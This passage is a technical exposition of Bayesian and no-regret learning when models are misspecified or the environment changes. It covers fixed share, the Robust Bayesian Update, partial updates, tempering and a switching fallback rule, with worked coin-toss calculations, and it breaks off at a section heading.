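Easley and colleagues show that the loss in this example is at least T/23, or 130 nats for 3,000 tosses. They treat the Bayesian's forecast after the change as if it were 50/50, which loses (3 ln 3 − 4 ln 2)/4, or 0.131 nats, per toss. The published formula has a plus sign instead of the minus, but the T/23 bound was calculated with the minus and is correct. The paper makes a similar error in the final log odds, which should be (T/6) ln 3, not (T/2) ln 3. Both are positive, so the conclusion still holds.

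The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes that one coin produced all 3,000 tosses. About 58% of them land heads, which a 3/4 coin explains better than a 1/4 coin does. The learner's usual guarantee still holds, so it loses at most 0.7 nats more than the 3/4 model. But that model is now a poor comparator, because it predicts badly while the 1/4 coin is in use. The learner's list includes both coins, but it gives no weight to the possibility that one replaces the other.

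No-regret methods have the same difficulty if they are guaranteed only to do almost as well as the best single fixed forecast. For these 3,000 tosses, that forecast is 0.58, and its total log loss is about 351 nats higher than that of someone who uses the right coin's probability in each period. The KT forecaster's loss is about 355 nats higher.

### Putting a little weight back

Easley and colleagues' repair, which they call the Robust Bayesian Update, adds one step to Bayes' rule. The learner starts with equal weights on its K models. After toss t, it

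1. updates the weights by Bayes' rule,
2. adds 1/t² to every weight, and
3. divides by 1 + K/t², so that the weights sum to one again.

No model's weight can then fall below 1/(t² + K) after toss t. With two models and 2,000 tosses, this minimum is about one in four million, so the log odds against the other model are at most 15.2 nats when the coin changes, compared with 1,099 for the ordinary Bayesian. At 0.549 nats per toss, the learner needs about 28 tosses to return to even odds.

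Easley and colleagues prove a regret bound for this rule when an adversary divides T rounds into n intervals and chooses a model from the list to generate the outcomes in each. With high probability, the learner's regret is at most of order n ln T against a comparator who knows the intervals in advance and uses the best fixed strategy in each. With only one interval, the regret stays below a constant with high probability, however large T is.

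The proof follows the weight of a wrong model within one interval. If the weight after the Bayes step is above t^(−3/2), adding 1/t² raises the model's log odds by at most 1/√t. The evidence against the model lowers them by a fixed average amount per toss, which is larger once t is large enough, so the weight keeps shrinking exponentially. Once the weight is below t^(−3/2), the added amount can't raise it above t^(−4/3) after the first six tosses. The sum of t^(−4/3) is only about 3.6 even over an infinite sequence, so the total damage from wrong models is limited. After a change, the new model starts with a weight of about 1/t² instead of one that has shrunk exponentially, so it takes over in a time proportional to ln t.

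Unlike most adaptive no-regret methods, this rule has constant regret when nothing changes. Easley and colleagues cite methods whose regret is also of order n ln T but keeps growing when nothing changes. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet on a coin whose bias is fixed. One knows the bias, and the other uses the Robust Bayesian Update with two models, one of them true. The second trader always keeps at least 16% of their combined wealth. An ordinary Bayesian with the same two models would keep at least a third.

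### The repair is a change of prior

The extra step looks like a departure from Bayes' rule, but it is exact Bayesian updating with a different prior. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced almost the same step in a method known as fixed share. After each Bayes update, the learner takes a fraction of the total weight, the share rate, and spreads it evenly over all the models. (In their original version, each model shares only with the others.) Their share rate is constant. In the Robust Bayesian Update it is K/(t² + K), as we can see by rewriting steps 2 and 3:

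new weight = (1 − share rate) × Bayesian posterior weight + share rate × 1/K

The bettor with one account per model can follow this rule too, by collecting a small fraction of all the money after each toss and dividing it evenly among the accounts. With two models, that fraction is one two-millionth after toss 2,000.

Suppose someone believes that after toss t, nature has probability K/(t² + K) of drawing a new model at random from the list, possibly the one already in use. To forecast the next toss, this person updates the weights on the outcome and then allows for the possible draw, which gives the formula above. This person's prior gives weight to every sequence of models, while an ordinary Bayesian's prior gives weight only to sequences that use the same model throughout.

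With two models, this prior gives a 38% chance that the coin never changes. The chance of any change after toss 2,000 is about one in 2,000, so by then the learner is almost certain that the coin will stay the same. If the coin does change, the learner still recovers within a few dozen tosses, for the same reason that a one-in-a-million prior weight adds so little loss.

The belief implied by a falling share rate is hard to defend. There is usually no reason why someone should be less likely to swap a coin because a learner has watched it for longer, and two people who started watching on different days would disagree about the risk of a swap tomorrow. Someone who thinks changes are equally likely at any time should use a constant share rate. The reason to use a falling rate is its guarantee. In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij use priors over sequences of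 models in this way, and state explicitly that these priors do not represent beliefs about how the data arise.

### A bound for every sequence

Once the rule has a prior, we can bound its loss on any sequence by the argument from the section on small prior weights. The learner's extra loss against any sequence of models is at most the logarithm of one over that sequence's prior weight. Write a_t for the share rate K/(t² + K), and take a sequence with n segments, each with a single model. Its prior weight is at least the product of

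- 1/K for the first model,
- 1 − a_t for every round without a change, and
- a_t/K for each of the n − 1 changes.

Now take minus the logarithm of each factor. The first gives ln K. A round without a change gives ln(1 + K/t²), which is at most K/t², and the sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6. A change after round t gives ln(t² + K), which is at most ln(T² + K). Therefore

extra loss ≤ ln K + Kπ²/6 + (n − 1) ln(T² + K)

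In the example, with a change after toss 2,000, the three terms are 0.7, 3.3 and 15.2 nats, about 19 in total. (Using the final T of 3,000 in the last term would make the total 20.) Some draws pick the model already in use, and counting those as rounds without a change lowers the total to 16.9. The ordinary Bayesian loses about 550 nats, including 0.7 from learning the first coin.

This bound has the same order as the one in Easley and colleagues' theorem, but it holds with certainty and doesn't require outcomes to be random. However, it compares the learner only with models on the list, while the theorem allows a comparison with the best fixed strategy in each interval.

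The term Kπ²/6 also shows that the rule works poorly for long lists of models. With 100 models, the share rate is still one half after the tenth toss, so the learner discards much of what it learns from the early tosses. For one change after toss 2,000, the more careful calculation gives a maximum extra loss of 46 nats. A share rate of 1/(t² + 1), which doesn't depend on the number of models, reduces this to 26. This rate adds 4.6 nats of loss per change but removes about 25 nats at the start.

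### How fast the share rate should fall

Herbster and Warmuth's constant share rate works well if the learner can guess how often the environment will change. For k changes in T rounds, they bound the extra loss by a term of order k ln K + k ln(T/k). The method needs only one weight per model and a fixed amount of work per weight in each round. Koolen and de Rooij point out that a badly chosen rate adds a loss proportional to T. They also analyse rates that fall roughly as 1/t, which don't require this guess but add a loss of order ln T even when nothing changes.

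The next table compares these rates for the models 3/4 and 1/4. For the three positive share rates, it gives the largest possible extra loss compared with someone who uses the right model in every period. For ordinary Bayes, it also gives the largest possible extra loss when the coin never changes, but the average extra loss when it does.

| Share rate | No change in 3,000 tosses | One change, after toss 2,000 of 3,000 | Change every 100 tosses, 3,000 in all | No change in 1,000,000 tosses |
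|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.7 | about 550 | about 800 | 0.7 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.2 | 9.8 | 223 | 501 |
| 1/t | 5.3 | 13.6 | 230 | 8.2 |
| 2/(t² + 2) | 1.6 | 16.9 | 411 | 1.6 |

The Robust Bayesian Update does best among the three positive rates if the coin never changes and worst if it changes often. Each change adds about 2 ln t nats to its loss, twice as much as with a rate of 1/t. A learner who expects frequent changes would do better with a constant rate. In the third column, a rate of 1/50 would lower the maximum to 164 nats.

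To keep the loss constant when nothing changes, the share rates must have a finite sum over all rounds. Rates of 1/t narrowly fail this condition, and using them amounts to assuming that changes will never stop. Koolen and de Rooij give a rate that falls only slightly faster than 1/t but has a finite sum. With this rate, a change at round t adds about ln t + 2 ln ln t nats to the loss. For the change after toss 2,000, their bound is about 14 nats, compared with 19 for the Robust Bayesian Update.

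The learner can also estimate the share rate from the data. Koolen and de Rooij describe a method by Volf and Willems that puts Jeffreys' prior on the rate, much as the KT forecaster does on the coin's bias. It loses at most (1/2) ln T + ln 2 nats more than the best constant rate, or 4.7 nats over 3,000 tosses. But its computation grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Spreading the weight evenly makes sense if every model is equally likely to come next. If a coin wears down slowly, its bias is more likely to move to a nearby value. Koolen and de Rooij also study learners who pass weight mainly between neighbouring models. With 101 models, choosing the next one from the whole list adds 4.6 nats to the loss per change, compared with 0.7 for choosing between the two neighbours.

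Fixed share also does well when the comparison covers only part of the sequence. Adaptive regret is the learner's loss over any stretch of rounds minus the loss of the best single model over the same stretch. Adamskyi, Koolen-Wijkstra and colleagues (2016) prove that for any method, some version of fixed share has a worst-case adaptive regret at least as small. They also show that two other natural approaches, based on restarting the learner and on models that are active only some of the time, both lead to fixed share. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) points out that a bound on adaptive regret also gives a bound on regret against a sequence of models, because that regret is the sum of the regrets over the segments.

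All of this assumes that the learner sees how every model would have done. Learners who see only the payoff of the option they chose have a harder time performing well relative to both a single fixed option and a changing sequence of options. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously* (2026) presents a method that achieves the best rates for both comparisons if the opponent fixes the losses in advance, and finds a fundamental difference between that case and one where the opponent reacts to the learner.

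### When the best model changes but the environment doesn't

Giving every model a minimum weight also helps when the environment is stable. The models may themselves learn, and a complicated model usually needs more data before it predicts well. The best model can therefore change from a simple one to a complicated one as data accumulate.

van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, show this with the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous one, and the other predicts it from the previous two. The simpler model does better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds up a lead of about 40,000 bits, or 27,700 nats. The other then predicts better, but it takes until about character 310,000 to make up the lead. A Bayesian who averages the two models keeps following the simpler one for all of that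 time, and so misses a gain of 40,000 bits. The weights reflect each model's total record, as in the coin example, when the learner needs to know which model predicts best now.

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij's remedy, the switch distribution, is a prior on sequences of models with a finite number of switches. It follows the simpler model at the start of the novel and switches to the other model almost as soon as that model begins to predict better. They concede that both models are crude and serve only as an illustration.

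Their main results concern a long-standing dilemma in statistics. Some methods for choosing between models, including the Bayesian one, eventually find the true model if it is on the list but can be slow to predict well. Others predict well sooner but may never settle on the true model. Under broad conditions, the switch distribution avoids both faults because its prior gives some weight to a switch at any time and some to there being no more switches. The Robust Bayesian Update also gives weight to both possibilities, and it is very close to a simplified version of the switch distribution in Koolen and de Rooij's paper. With weights proportional to 1/t², their formula for the share rate gives 1 − e^(−K/t²), which is almost equal to K/(t² + K) for large t.

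### Forgetting and restarting

A learner can also discount old evidence directly, commonly by raising every weight to a power slightly below one before each update and then rescaling. This multiplies the log odds by that power, called the forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.99, the log odds between the models 3/4 and 1/4 level off at about 55 nats. After a change, they take about 69 tosses to reach zero, and the learner loses about 38 nats in that time. A factor of 0.9 cuts the delay to about 7 tosses, but the forecast then depends mainly on the last ten or so tosses, and a run of unlikely results can make it inaccurate even if the coin is stable.

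The forgetting factor can change with the data. In *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026), the factor stays close to one, preserving a long memory, while new observations resemble the weighted history, and falls when they differ. In a simulation with a change at round 1,000, the factor dropped soon afterwards and then returned to nearly one.

Another approach is to look for a change and restart when the evidence for one is strong enough. Suppose the learner restarts once the tosses since some earlier point favour the 1/4 model over the 3/4 model by 8 nats. If the 3/4 coin is still in use, the chance that the tosses from any given starting point ever reach this threshold is at most e^(−8), or about one in 3,000. After a real change, reaching it takes about 15 tosses, during which the learner loses about 8 nats. A threshold of 12 nats would lower the limit on the chance of a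 false alarm by a factor of about 55 but lengthen the delay to about 22 tosses.

This calculation is easy because the learner knows each coin's probability of heads. If the learner doesn't know the distributions and they change several times, it may detect some changes late and miss others. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) measures how much these errors reduce the accuracy of the learner's estimates, without assuming that every change is large enough to detect.

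A false alarm about a change does less harm if the learner keeps part of what it has learned. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for controlling robots whose dynamics may change, uses ordinary Bayesian updates until a detector signals a change. It then keeps the current posterior but multiplies its certainty by a chosen factor. A factor of one keeps the full memory, and a factor near zero amounts to a complete restart.

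Fixed share can also be used to detect changes. The original method needs a finite list of models, but *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends it to an infinite list for this purpose.

A learner can discount the past and still follow Bayes' rule. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proposes a test for forgetting, in which a learner simulates future outcomes from its own forecasts and updates on them. If this changes its forecasts for the more distant future on average, it has forgotten something. Exact Bayesian updating passes this test, while approximate methods may fail it. Fixed share passes because it is exact updating with a prior that allows for changes. It gives an old toss less weight in its next forecast only because the coin may have changed since then.

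### A new coin that is not on the list

None of these methods helps if the new distribution is missing from the learner's list. Suppose a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 replaces the 3/4 coin, and the list still contains only 3/4 and 1/4. The 3/4 model is still the nearest, so a learner who uses the Robust Bayesian Update keeps forecasting about 0.75 and loses 0.054 nats per toss, as does an ordinary Bayesian. Easley and colleagues say that their rule does not deal with misspecification, and that the learner's regret may then be linear.

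For a coin, the learner can instead allow for every possible bias. Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Adams and MacKay introduced in 2007, keeps a probability for every possible time since the last change and, for each, a separate posterior based only on the tosses since then. Suppose a learner uses the KT forecaster for each of these posteriors and expects a change once in 3,000 tosses on average. If 2,000 tosses of one coin are followed by 1,000 of another, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed forecast for each period by at most about 18 nats, whatever the biases of the two coins. The learner would still miss a pattern such as strictly alternating heads and tails, just as the KT forecaster did.

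## Partial Bayesian updates that learn the best mixture of models

A learner who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each outcome can learn the best mixture of its models, where Bayes' rule would settle on the best single one. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the list holds the models 3/4 and 1/4. Over 10,000 tosses, the Bayesian loses about 174 nats to someone who knows the coin. A learner who moves 1% of the way each time loses about 16. (The coin figures, the proofs of the regret bounds and the other small worked examples are again calculations made here.)

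### Moving part of the way

The partial update is

new weight = (1 − γ) × old weight + γ × Bayesian posterior weight

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Suppose γ is 0.1 and both models start with a weight of 1/2, so the first forecast for heads is 0.5. After a head, Bayes' rule would raise the weight of the 3/4 model to 0.75. The partial update raises it to 0.525, and the next forecast is 0.5125.

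The psychologists Phillips and Edwards introduced this rule in 1966, and Massari's under-reacting traders follow it. It also has a simple meaning in a betting market where each bettor holds one model. Suppose each bettor follows their own model with a fraction γ of their money and copies the market price with the rest. Money bet at the market price neither gains nor loses, so outcome x multiplies the wealth of bettor k by

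1 − γ + γ p_k(x)/m(x)

This is exactly the factor by which the partial update changes the weight of model k.

### Why the weights stop at the best mixture

In the example, a weight of 5/6 on the 3/4 model gives a forecast of exactly 2/3. Bayes' rule then raises the weight to 15/16 after a head and lowers it to 5/8 after a tail. Heads come up twice as often as tails, so the average weight after the update is still 5/6, and a Bayesian update therefore leaves the right mixture unchanged on average.

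The Bayesian still can't stay at the best mixture, because each update starts from wherever the last one ended and the changes multiply. Suppose the 3/4 model has almost all the weight. A head then divides the weight of the 1/4 model by about 3, and a tail multiplies it by about 3, so two heads and a tail reduce it to about a third. With a partial update of γ = 0.1, a head multiplies the same weight by 0.933 and a tail multiplies it by 1.2, so two heads and a tail raise it by 4.5%. In this example, the 1/4 model recovers from a very small weight for any γ below about 0.35.

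In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) prove a general version for a γ that shrinks over time. They assume finitely many models and outcomes, independent outcomes from a fixed distribution, and models that give every possible outcome positive probability. The learner's forecast then converges to the mixture with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, which is the truth itself if some mixture equals it. If the coin's bias were 0.8 instead, no mixture of 3/4 and 1/4 would equal it, and the learner would settle on 3/4, as a Bayesian does.

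The proof uses stochastic approximation, a method for studying processes that take small random steps. It splits each update into an average part and a random part:

new weights = old weights + γ × (average posterior − old weights) + γ × noise

The noise averages to zero, and its effect becomes negligible as γ shrinks, so the weights follow the smooth path that the average part alone would produce. Along that path, the expected log loss of the forecast falls except at points where the weights stop moving. The example has three such points: all the weight on 3/4, all the weight on 1/4, and the 5/6 mixture.

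The last step shows that the learner can't end at a wrong resting point. At each such point, at least one model in the best mixture has zero weight, but its weight would grow on average if it were slightly positive. The learner starts with positive weights, and the partial update never reduces a positive weight to zero, so the process moves away from these points. This step was the hardest to prove because the resting points can form a continuous line, a case the standard theorems don't cover.

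The theorem requires γ to fall to zero slowly enough that its values add up to infinity. Both 1/n and 1/√n qualify, where n counts the tosses. The April 2025 version of Bervoets and colleagues' paper had a stricter condition that ruled out 1/√n. With 1/n, the remaining error in the example eventually shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 80 times as many tosses. With 1/√n, the learner loses roughly 10 nats over the first 10,000 tosses.

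The learner can also make mistakes in calculating the posterior, as long as they average to zero. Ordinary updating is more sensitive to mistakes, and Easley and colleagues found that small errors in weighing the evidence could prevent it from converging. But the partial updater must not react more strongly to outcomes that confirm its beliefs. Bervoets and colleagues consider a learner that has the same coin and models but multiplies γ by 3/4 after a confirming toss and by 1/4 after a contradicting one. This learner can settle on a weight of 3/10 for the 3/4 model and forecast 0.4 for heads. It then loses 0.145 nats per toss, compared with 0.017 for the Bayesian.

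### A constant γ

If γ stays constant and the list is misspecified, the weights may never converge. In the example, the forecast keeps fluctuating around 2/3. Bervoets and colleagues prove that as γ shrinks, the share of time the weights spend near the best mixture approaches one.

The choice of γ therefore balances slow learning against permanent fluctuation. The next table gives rough averages for the example, starting from equal weights.

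| γ | Typical distance of the forecast from 2/3 | Loss to the true distribution over 10,000 tosses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.083 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 0.019 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 16 |
| 0.002 | 0.006 | 63 |

The distances are measured after the learning period, which for γ = 0.002 takes up much of the 10,000 tosses. A KT forecaster, which needs no list of models, would lose only about 4.3 nats. For a coin, the partial update is therefore a poor substitute for a prior over every bias. But it needs only one weight per model, however complicated the models are, while a Bayesian who wants to compete with every mixture must track a distribution over all the mixtures.

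If the true model is on the list, a learner with a constant γ eventually finds it. Bervoets and colleagues credit the proof to Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2010). γ can also vary from round to round, provided the learner sets it before seeing the outcome. If γ can depend on the outcome, the learner may converge to a wrong model.

### Two regret bounds for every sequence

The partial update is also a method for minimizing regret. The proofs track how the weights change, as the proof for exponential weights did, and assume nothing about how the outcomes arise.

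Take a single model k first, with starting weight w(k) and a constant γ. Each outcome multiplies its weight by 1 − γ + γ p_k(x)/m(x), which is a weighted average of 1 and p_k(x)/m(x). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

ln (new weight / old weight) ≥ γ × [ln p_k(x) − ln m(x)]

The bracket is the learner's log loss in that round minus the model's. Adding up all the rounds gives γ times the regret on the right. The left side adds up to the logarithm of the final weight divided by the starting weight, which can't exceed ln(1/w(k)) because no weight exceeds one. Therefore

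regret against model k ≤ ln(1/w(k)) / γ

For γ = 1, this is the usual Bayesian bound. With three equally weighted models, lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raises the maximum from 1.1 to 11 nats, but it still doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

For a mixture, suppose that γ is at most 1/2, all K models start with equal weights, and no model gives any outcome more than M times the probability that another model gives it. Write u(k) for the weights in the mixture, u(x) for its forecast, and r_k for p_k(x)/m(x) − 1. Because r_k lies between −1 and M − 1, γr_k is never below −1/2. For such numbers, ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z², so

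ln (new weight of k / old weight of k) ≥ γr_k − γ²M²

Now average this over the models using the weights u(k). The average of r_k is u(x)/m(x) − 1, which is at least ln u(x) − ln m(x), the learner's loss minus the mixture's. Over T rounds, the left side adds up to at most ln K, since every weight starts at 1/K. Dividing by γ gives

regret against any mixture ≤ (ln K)/γ + γM²T

Increasing γ shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The best choice is γ = √(ln K / T)/M, for which the regret is at most 2M√(T ln K). The regret per round against every mixture therefore goes to zero as T grows, on every sequence.

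This guarantee is weak for short sequences. With the models 3/4 and 1/4, M is 3, and the bound for 10,000 tosses is 500 nats. The Bayesian loses only 174 nats on the 2/3 coin over the same number of tosses. The bound falls below the Bayesian's loss only after about 83,000 tosses. However, the partial update does much better than its guarantee when the outcomes are random.

### An older algorithm with the same formula

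Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues (1997) use the same formula in *A Comparison of New and Old Algorithms for a Mixture Estimation Problem* to find the best mixture for a sample that has already been collected. For each observation, their method calculates the posterior that Bayes' rule would give from the current weights. It then averages these posteriors over the sample and moves the weights toward the average, with a learning rate η that sets the step size. They call this the EM_η update and credit its general form to Peters and Walker (1978). With one observation per step, it is exactly the partial update, with η in place of γ.

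A learning rate of one gives the EM algorithm, a standard way to fit mixtures. EM can take full steps because it averages out the noise over the sample before changing the weights. Helmbold and colleagues found that rates above one reached the answer faster. A learner who sees one toss at a time has to take small steps so that the noise averages out over many rounds.

Their regret bounds are for a similar update, the exponentiated gradient update, which they found easier to analyse. It multiplies each weight by exp(η p_k(x)/m(x)) and then rescales the weights. When η is small, it makes almost the same changes as the partial update. Helmbold, Schapire and colleagues (1998), in *On-Line Portfolio Selection Using Multiplicative Updates*, apply it to stocks and prove a bound that holds for every sequence of prices. With η tuned, the bound in the notation used here is M√(T ln K / 2), about a third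 of the bound derived above for the partial update. For the coin example, it is 177 nats over 10,000 tosses.

If p_k(x) is the return on stock k when outcome x occurs, the best mixture is the best constantly rebalanced portfolio. Cover's universal portfolio has a stronger guarantee than the exponentiated gradient method, but its computation appears to grow exponentially with the number of stocks. On 22 years of prices from the New York Stock Exchange, exponentiated gradient earned more than both Cover's method and the best single stock. The analysis ignores trading commissions, which would reduce the profit from rebalancing every day.

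### Tempered updates still choose one model

Tempering also makes a learner react less to evidence, but its long-run effect is different. A tempered update raises each model's probability for the outcome to a power η below one, which multiplies every change in the log odds by η. Evidence that favours the 3/4 model over the 1/4 model on average therefore still favours it after tempering, but the odds shift more slowly. In the example with almost all the weight on 3/4, two heads and a tail cut the 1/4 model's weight to a third of its former value under Bayes' rule, and to 90% under tempering with η = 0.1. The Bayesian and tempered learners both end up certain of 3/4. The partial update with γ = 0.1 instead raises the 1/4 model's weight by 4.5%.

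Bervoets and colleagues make this comparison in general and attribute the difference to scale. Tempering shrinks changes in the logarithms of the weights, while the partial update shrinks changes in the weights themselves. They state the result for powers that vary over time, but it can fail if the powers shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, because the total evidence then stays limited and the weights need not settle on one model.

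Tempering nonetheless fixed most of the problem in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, where ordinary updating had favoured models with too many variables. The two results are compatible because the Bayesian in the regressions had not reached the nearest single model, and tempering can bring a learner back to it. With a fixed short list, the Bayesian already reaches that model, and the remaining loss comes from the lack of a better mixture, which tempering can't provide.

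In the example from Grünwald and Langford above, the good classifier's log loss of 50.0 nats slightly exceeded the lucky bad classifier's prior penalty of 48.5. With η = 1/2, the loss counts as only 25.0 nats and the penalty stays the same, so the good classifier outweighs the lucky one, as well as the much larger number of bad classifiers that were only partly lucky. Tempering gives the prior more influence relative to the data, which helps when there are so many models that some will fit well by chance.

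### SafeBayes

The SafeBayes method of Grünwald and van Ommen chooses η from the data. A recent version for networks appears in Labarthe (2026), in *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified*. His models place each member of a network at a point in space and make links between nearby members more likely. The method

1. lists several values of η, here 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1,
2. divides the possible links at random into blocks,
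3. for each η, forecasts every block from the tempered posterior based on the earlier blocks and adds up the log loss, and
4. keeps the η with the lowest total.

The original method scores each η by the posterior-weighted average of the individual models' log losses, instead of the log loss of their average forecast. In the regressions, scoring the average forecast would give little reason to lower η, because that forecast had excellent log loss despite the bad models in it.

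Labarthe tested the method on six real networks, including friendships in a karate club and contacts among dolphins. The best η was below one in every case. For the dolphins, with points on a flat plane, it was 0.3, and it stayed at 0.3 when he changed the number of blocks and the share of the data used at the start. He tried no values above one, so the test could not have favoured a learner who updates more strongly than Bayes' rule prescribes.

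He argues that the flatter posterior in effect simulates a mixture of models. That can explain the gains on a single network of limited size. But the posterior can't keep simulating a mixture indefinitely for a learner with a short list of models, because the tempered weights still concentrate on one model as independent data accumulate.

### Can the data identify η?

A check can guide the choice of η only if its result depends on both η and the data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) studies a method proposed by Zafar and Nicholls (2024), which simulates new data from the fitted model and picks the smallest η for which the real data do not look unusual by comparison. Le shows that this check doesn't distinguish between values of η as intended in ordinary linear regression with normal noise and a standard uninformative prior. If the noise variance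 is known, the result is the same for every η. If the variance is unknown, the result depends on η, the number of observations and the number of variables, but not on the data.

The method's choice of η is then settled before anyone collects data, and it is usually the smallest value on the list. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes contained 97 to 99%. They were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as intervals from an η chosen for how well it predicted held-out data. Le limits the claim to these simple models and leaves open how well the check works in others, including the complex language model on which Zafar and Nicholls tested it.

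Choosing η by its forecasts also has a limit. Tempering hardly affects predictions in large samples, according to McLatchie and colleagues (2024), whom Le cites. For example, suppose a learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias sees 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The learner's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.69996 with η = 1 and 0.6996 with η = 0.1, so log loss can hardly distinguish the two values of η. But the learner's uncertainty about the bias is about three times as large with η = 0.1. The best η may have been easier to find in Labarthe's work because his networks were small and his models had many parameters.

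Other methods set η to get the uncertainty right rather than the forecast. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for η that matches the posterior's spread to how much the estimate would vary between samples. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, adjusts η until intervals contain the target as often as they should. Checking this normally requires refitting the model many times. Sugasawa avoids most of that work by giving the observations random weights and reusing one set of calculations. Both papers cite a comparison by Wu and Martin (2023), which Onizuka reads as showing that no method handles every case of severe misspecification.

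For the faulty machine that records every coin toss twice, setting η to 1/2 would exactly undo the double counting. But Onizuka's formula would give an η of one, because it assumes that the observations are independent. The choice of η depends on an assumption about what is wrong with the model. Jewson adds that when there are several parameters, a single η can't in general correct the uncertainty about all of them.

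### Forecasting from outside the list

Combining models can reduce a learner's regret even when that regret is measured against the best single model. Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021), in *Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, compare learners who must forecast with one model from a family with learners who may combine several. For many families and losses, learners restricted to one model have regret of at least order √(εT) against the best model in the family, where ε is the family's total variation distance from the truth. A learner who combines forecasts can keep this regret to order d ln T for a family with d parameters, whatever distribution generates the data.

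A fair coin and two models, which give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.4, show where the gap comes from. A learner that must forecast 0.6 or 0.4 on every toss has the same expected loss whichever it picks, but by chance one model will fit the actual sequence better. Over 10,000 tosses, the learner's expected regret against that model is about 16 nats, however it chooses between them. A Bayesian who averages the two models never falls more than 0.7 nats behind the better one.

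Ordinary Bayesian forecasts already have this advantage, because they average several models and the average is usually not one of the models on the list. They can lose it against the best mixture as the weights concentrate on one model. Marsden and colleagues show that for some families of models, no learner can improve on the rate of d ln T, even one that may use any mixture of the models. Their result supports combining models in general, not the partial update in particular.

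### Good forecasts and the wrong state

A learner who forecasts well may still be wrong about which model is true. This matters when the models stand for states of the world and the learner has to act on the state. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two states and a signal that is either high or low. In the true state, the signal is high with probability 2/3. The learner wrongly believes that it is high with probability 1/10 in that state and 9/10 in the other. Bayes' rule makes the learner certain of the wrong state. The partial update with a shrinking γ ends with a weight of 7/24 on the true state, because that mixture forecasts a high signal with probability 2/3.

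If the learner's beliefs about the two states are swapped, Bayes' rule ends with a weight of one on the true state, while the partial update ends with only 17/24. The partial update's forecast of the signal is again exactly right, and the Bayesian's forecast of 9/10 is wrong. So compared with Bayes' rule, the partial update improves the learner's belief about the state in one case and worsens it in the other. Bervoets and colleagues state that, in general, the partial update can come closer to the true state only when Bayes' rule fails to identify it.

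The gain in the first case is also limited. A weight of 7/24 is below one half, so a learner who has to name the more likely state still names the wrong one. But the partial updater is not certain of that state, so it would refuse some of the bets that would ruin the Bayesian.

Even when the list contains the true model, the partial update may fail to identify it. An example is the 0.7 coin with models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, equal starting weights, and γ = 1/n. An equal mixture of 0.8 and 0.6 also forecasts 0.7, so once the forecast is right, the updates shift hardly any weight to the true model. Its weight stays close to one third forever, while an ordinary Bayesian would be nearly certain of it after a few hundred tosses. With a constant γ of 0.1, the weight approaches one but takes on the order of 10,000 tosses to pass 90%.

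This example also counts against using the rule to test the list of models, as Bervoets and colleagues propose. They say the list must be misspecified if the weights do not settle on one model, and they require only that no two models are identical. With γ = 1/n, the test would reject the list of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 although it contains the true model. It would also pass the list of 3/4 and 1/4 for a coin with a bias of 0.8, because the weights settle on 3/4.

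Bervoets and colleagues describe a learner who assumes that diet and sleep affect health independently of each other, when in fact diet also affects sleep. Mixing several models that each treat diet and sleep as independent can still produce a forecast in which they are correlated. If one model gives good diet and good sleep a 90% chance each and another gives them 10% each, an equal mixture gives a 41% chance that both are good, compared with 25% if they were independent. The learner comes to forecast the right correlation, but Bervoets and colleagues also say that it converges to the correct causal model. The same correlation would appear if sleep affected diet, so someone can't tell from the forecast alone whether changing their diet would improve their sleep.

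## Bayesian learning with a no-regret fallback

A learner who doubts the list of models can run a Bayesian and a no-regret method side by side. If the learner divides the starting money equally between the two, its total loss is at most 0.7 nats higher than that of the better one, on every sequence. Easley and colleagues propose a different combination, which follows the Bayesian alone and abandons it for good if it falls too far behind. Under log loss, splitting the money is simpler and costs far less when the prior is wrong. With most other losses that option disappears, and the learner needs other methods. (The coin figures and other small worked examples are again calculations made here.)

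### The switching rule

The rule repeats four steps in each round t:

1. The Bayesian and the fallback each make a forecast from the outcomes so far.
2. The learner bets on the Bayesian's forecast, or on the fallback's if it has already switched.
3. The learner adds the Bayesian's log loss minus the fallback's to a running total, D_t.
4. If D_t has reached a threshold b_t, the learner switches permanently to the fallback.

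D_t is the Bayesian's regret minus the fallback's. The comparator's loss cancels in this subtraction, so the learner can calculate D_t without knowing the best forecast in hindsight. The fallback has learned from every outcome since the start, so it is ready if the learner switches to it.

The threshold is

b_t = L √(2t ln(π²t² / (6 δ w_min)))

Here L is the largest possible log loss in one round, w_min is the smallest prior weight, and δ is the allowed chance of a false switch (a switch when the true model is on the list). The threshold grows slightly faster than √t. L is finite only if both learners always give every outcome some minimum probability.

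### What the rule guarantees

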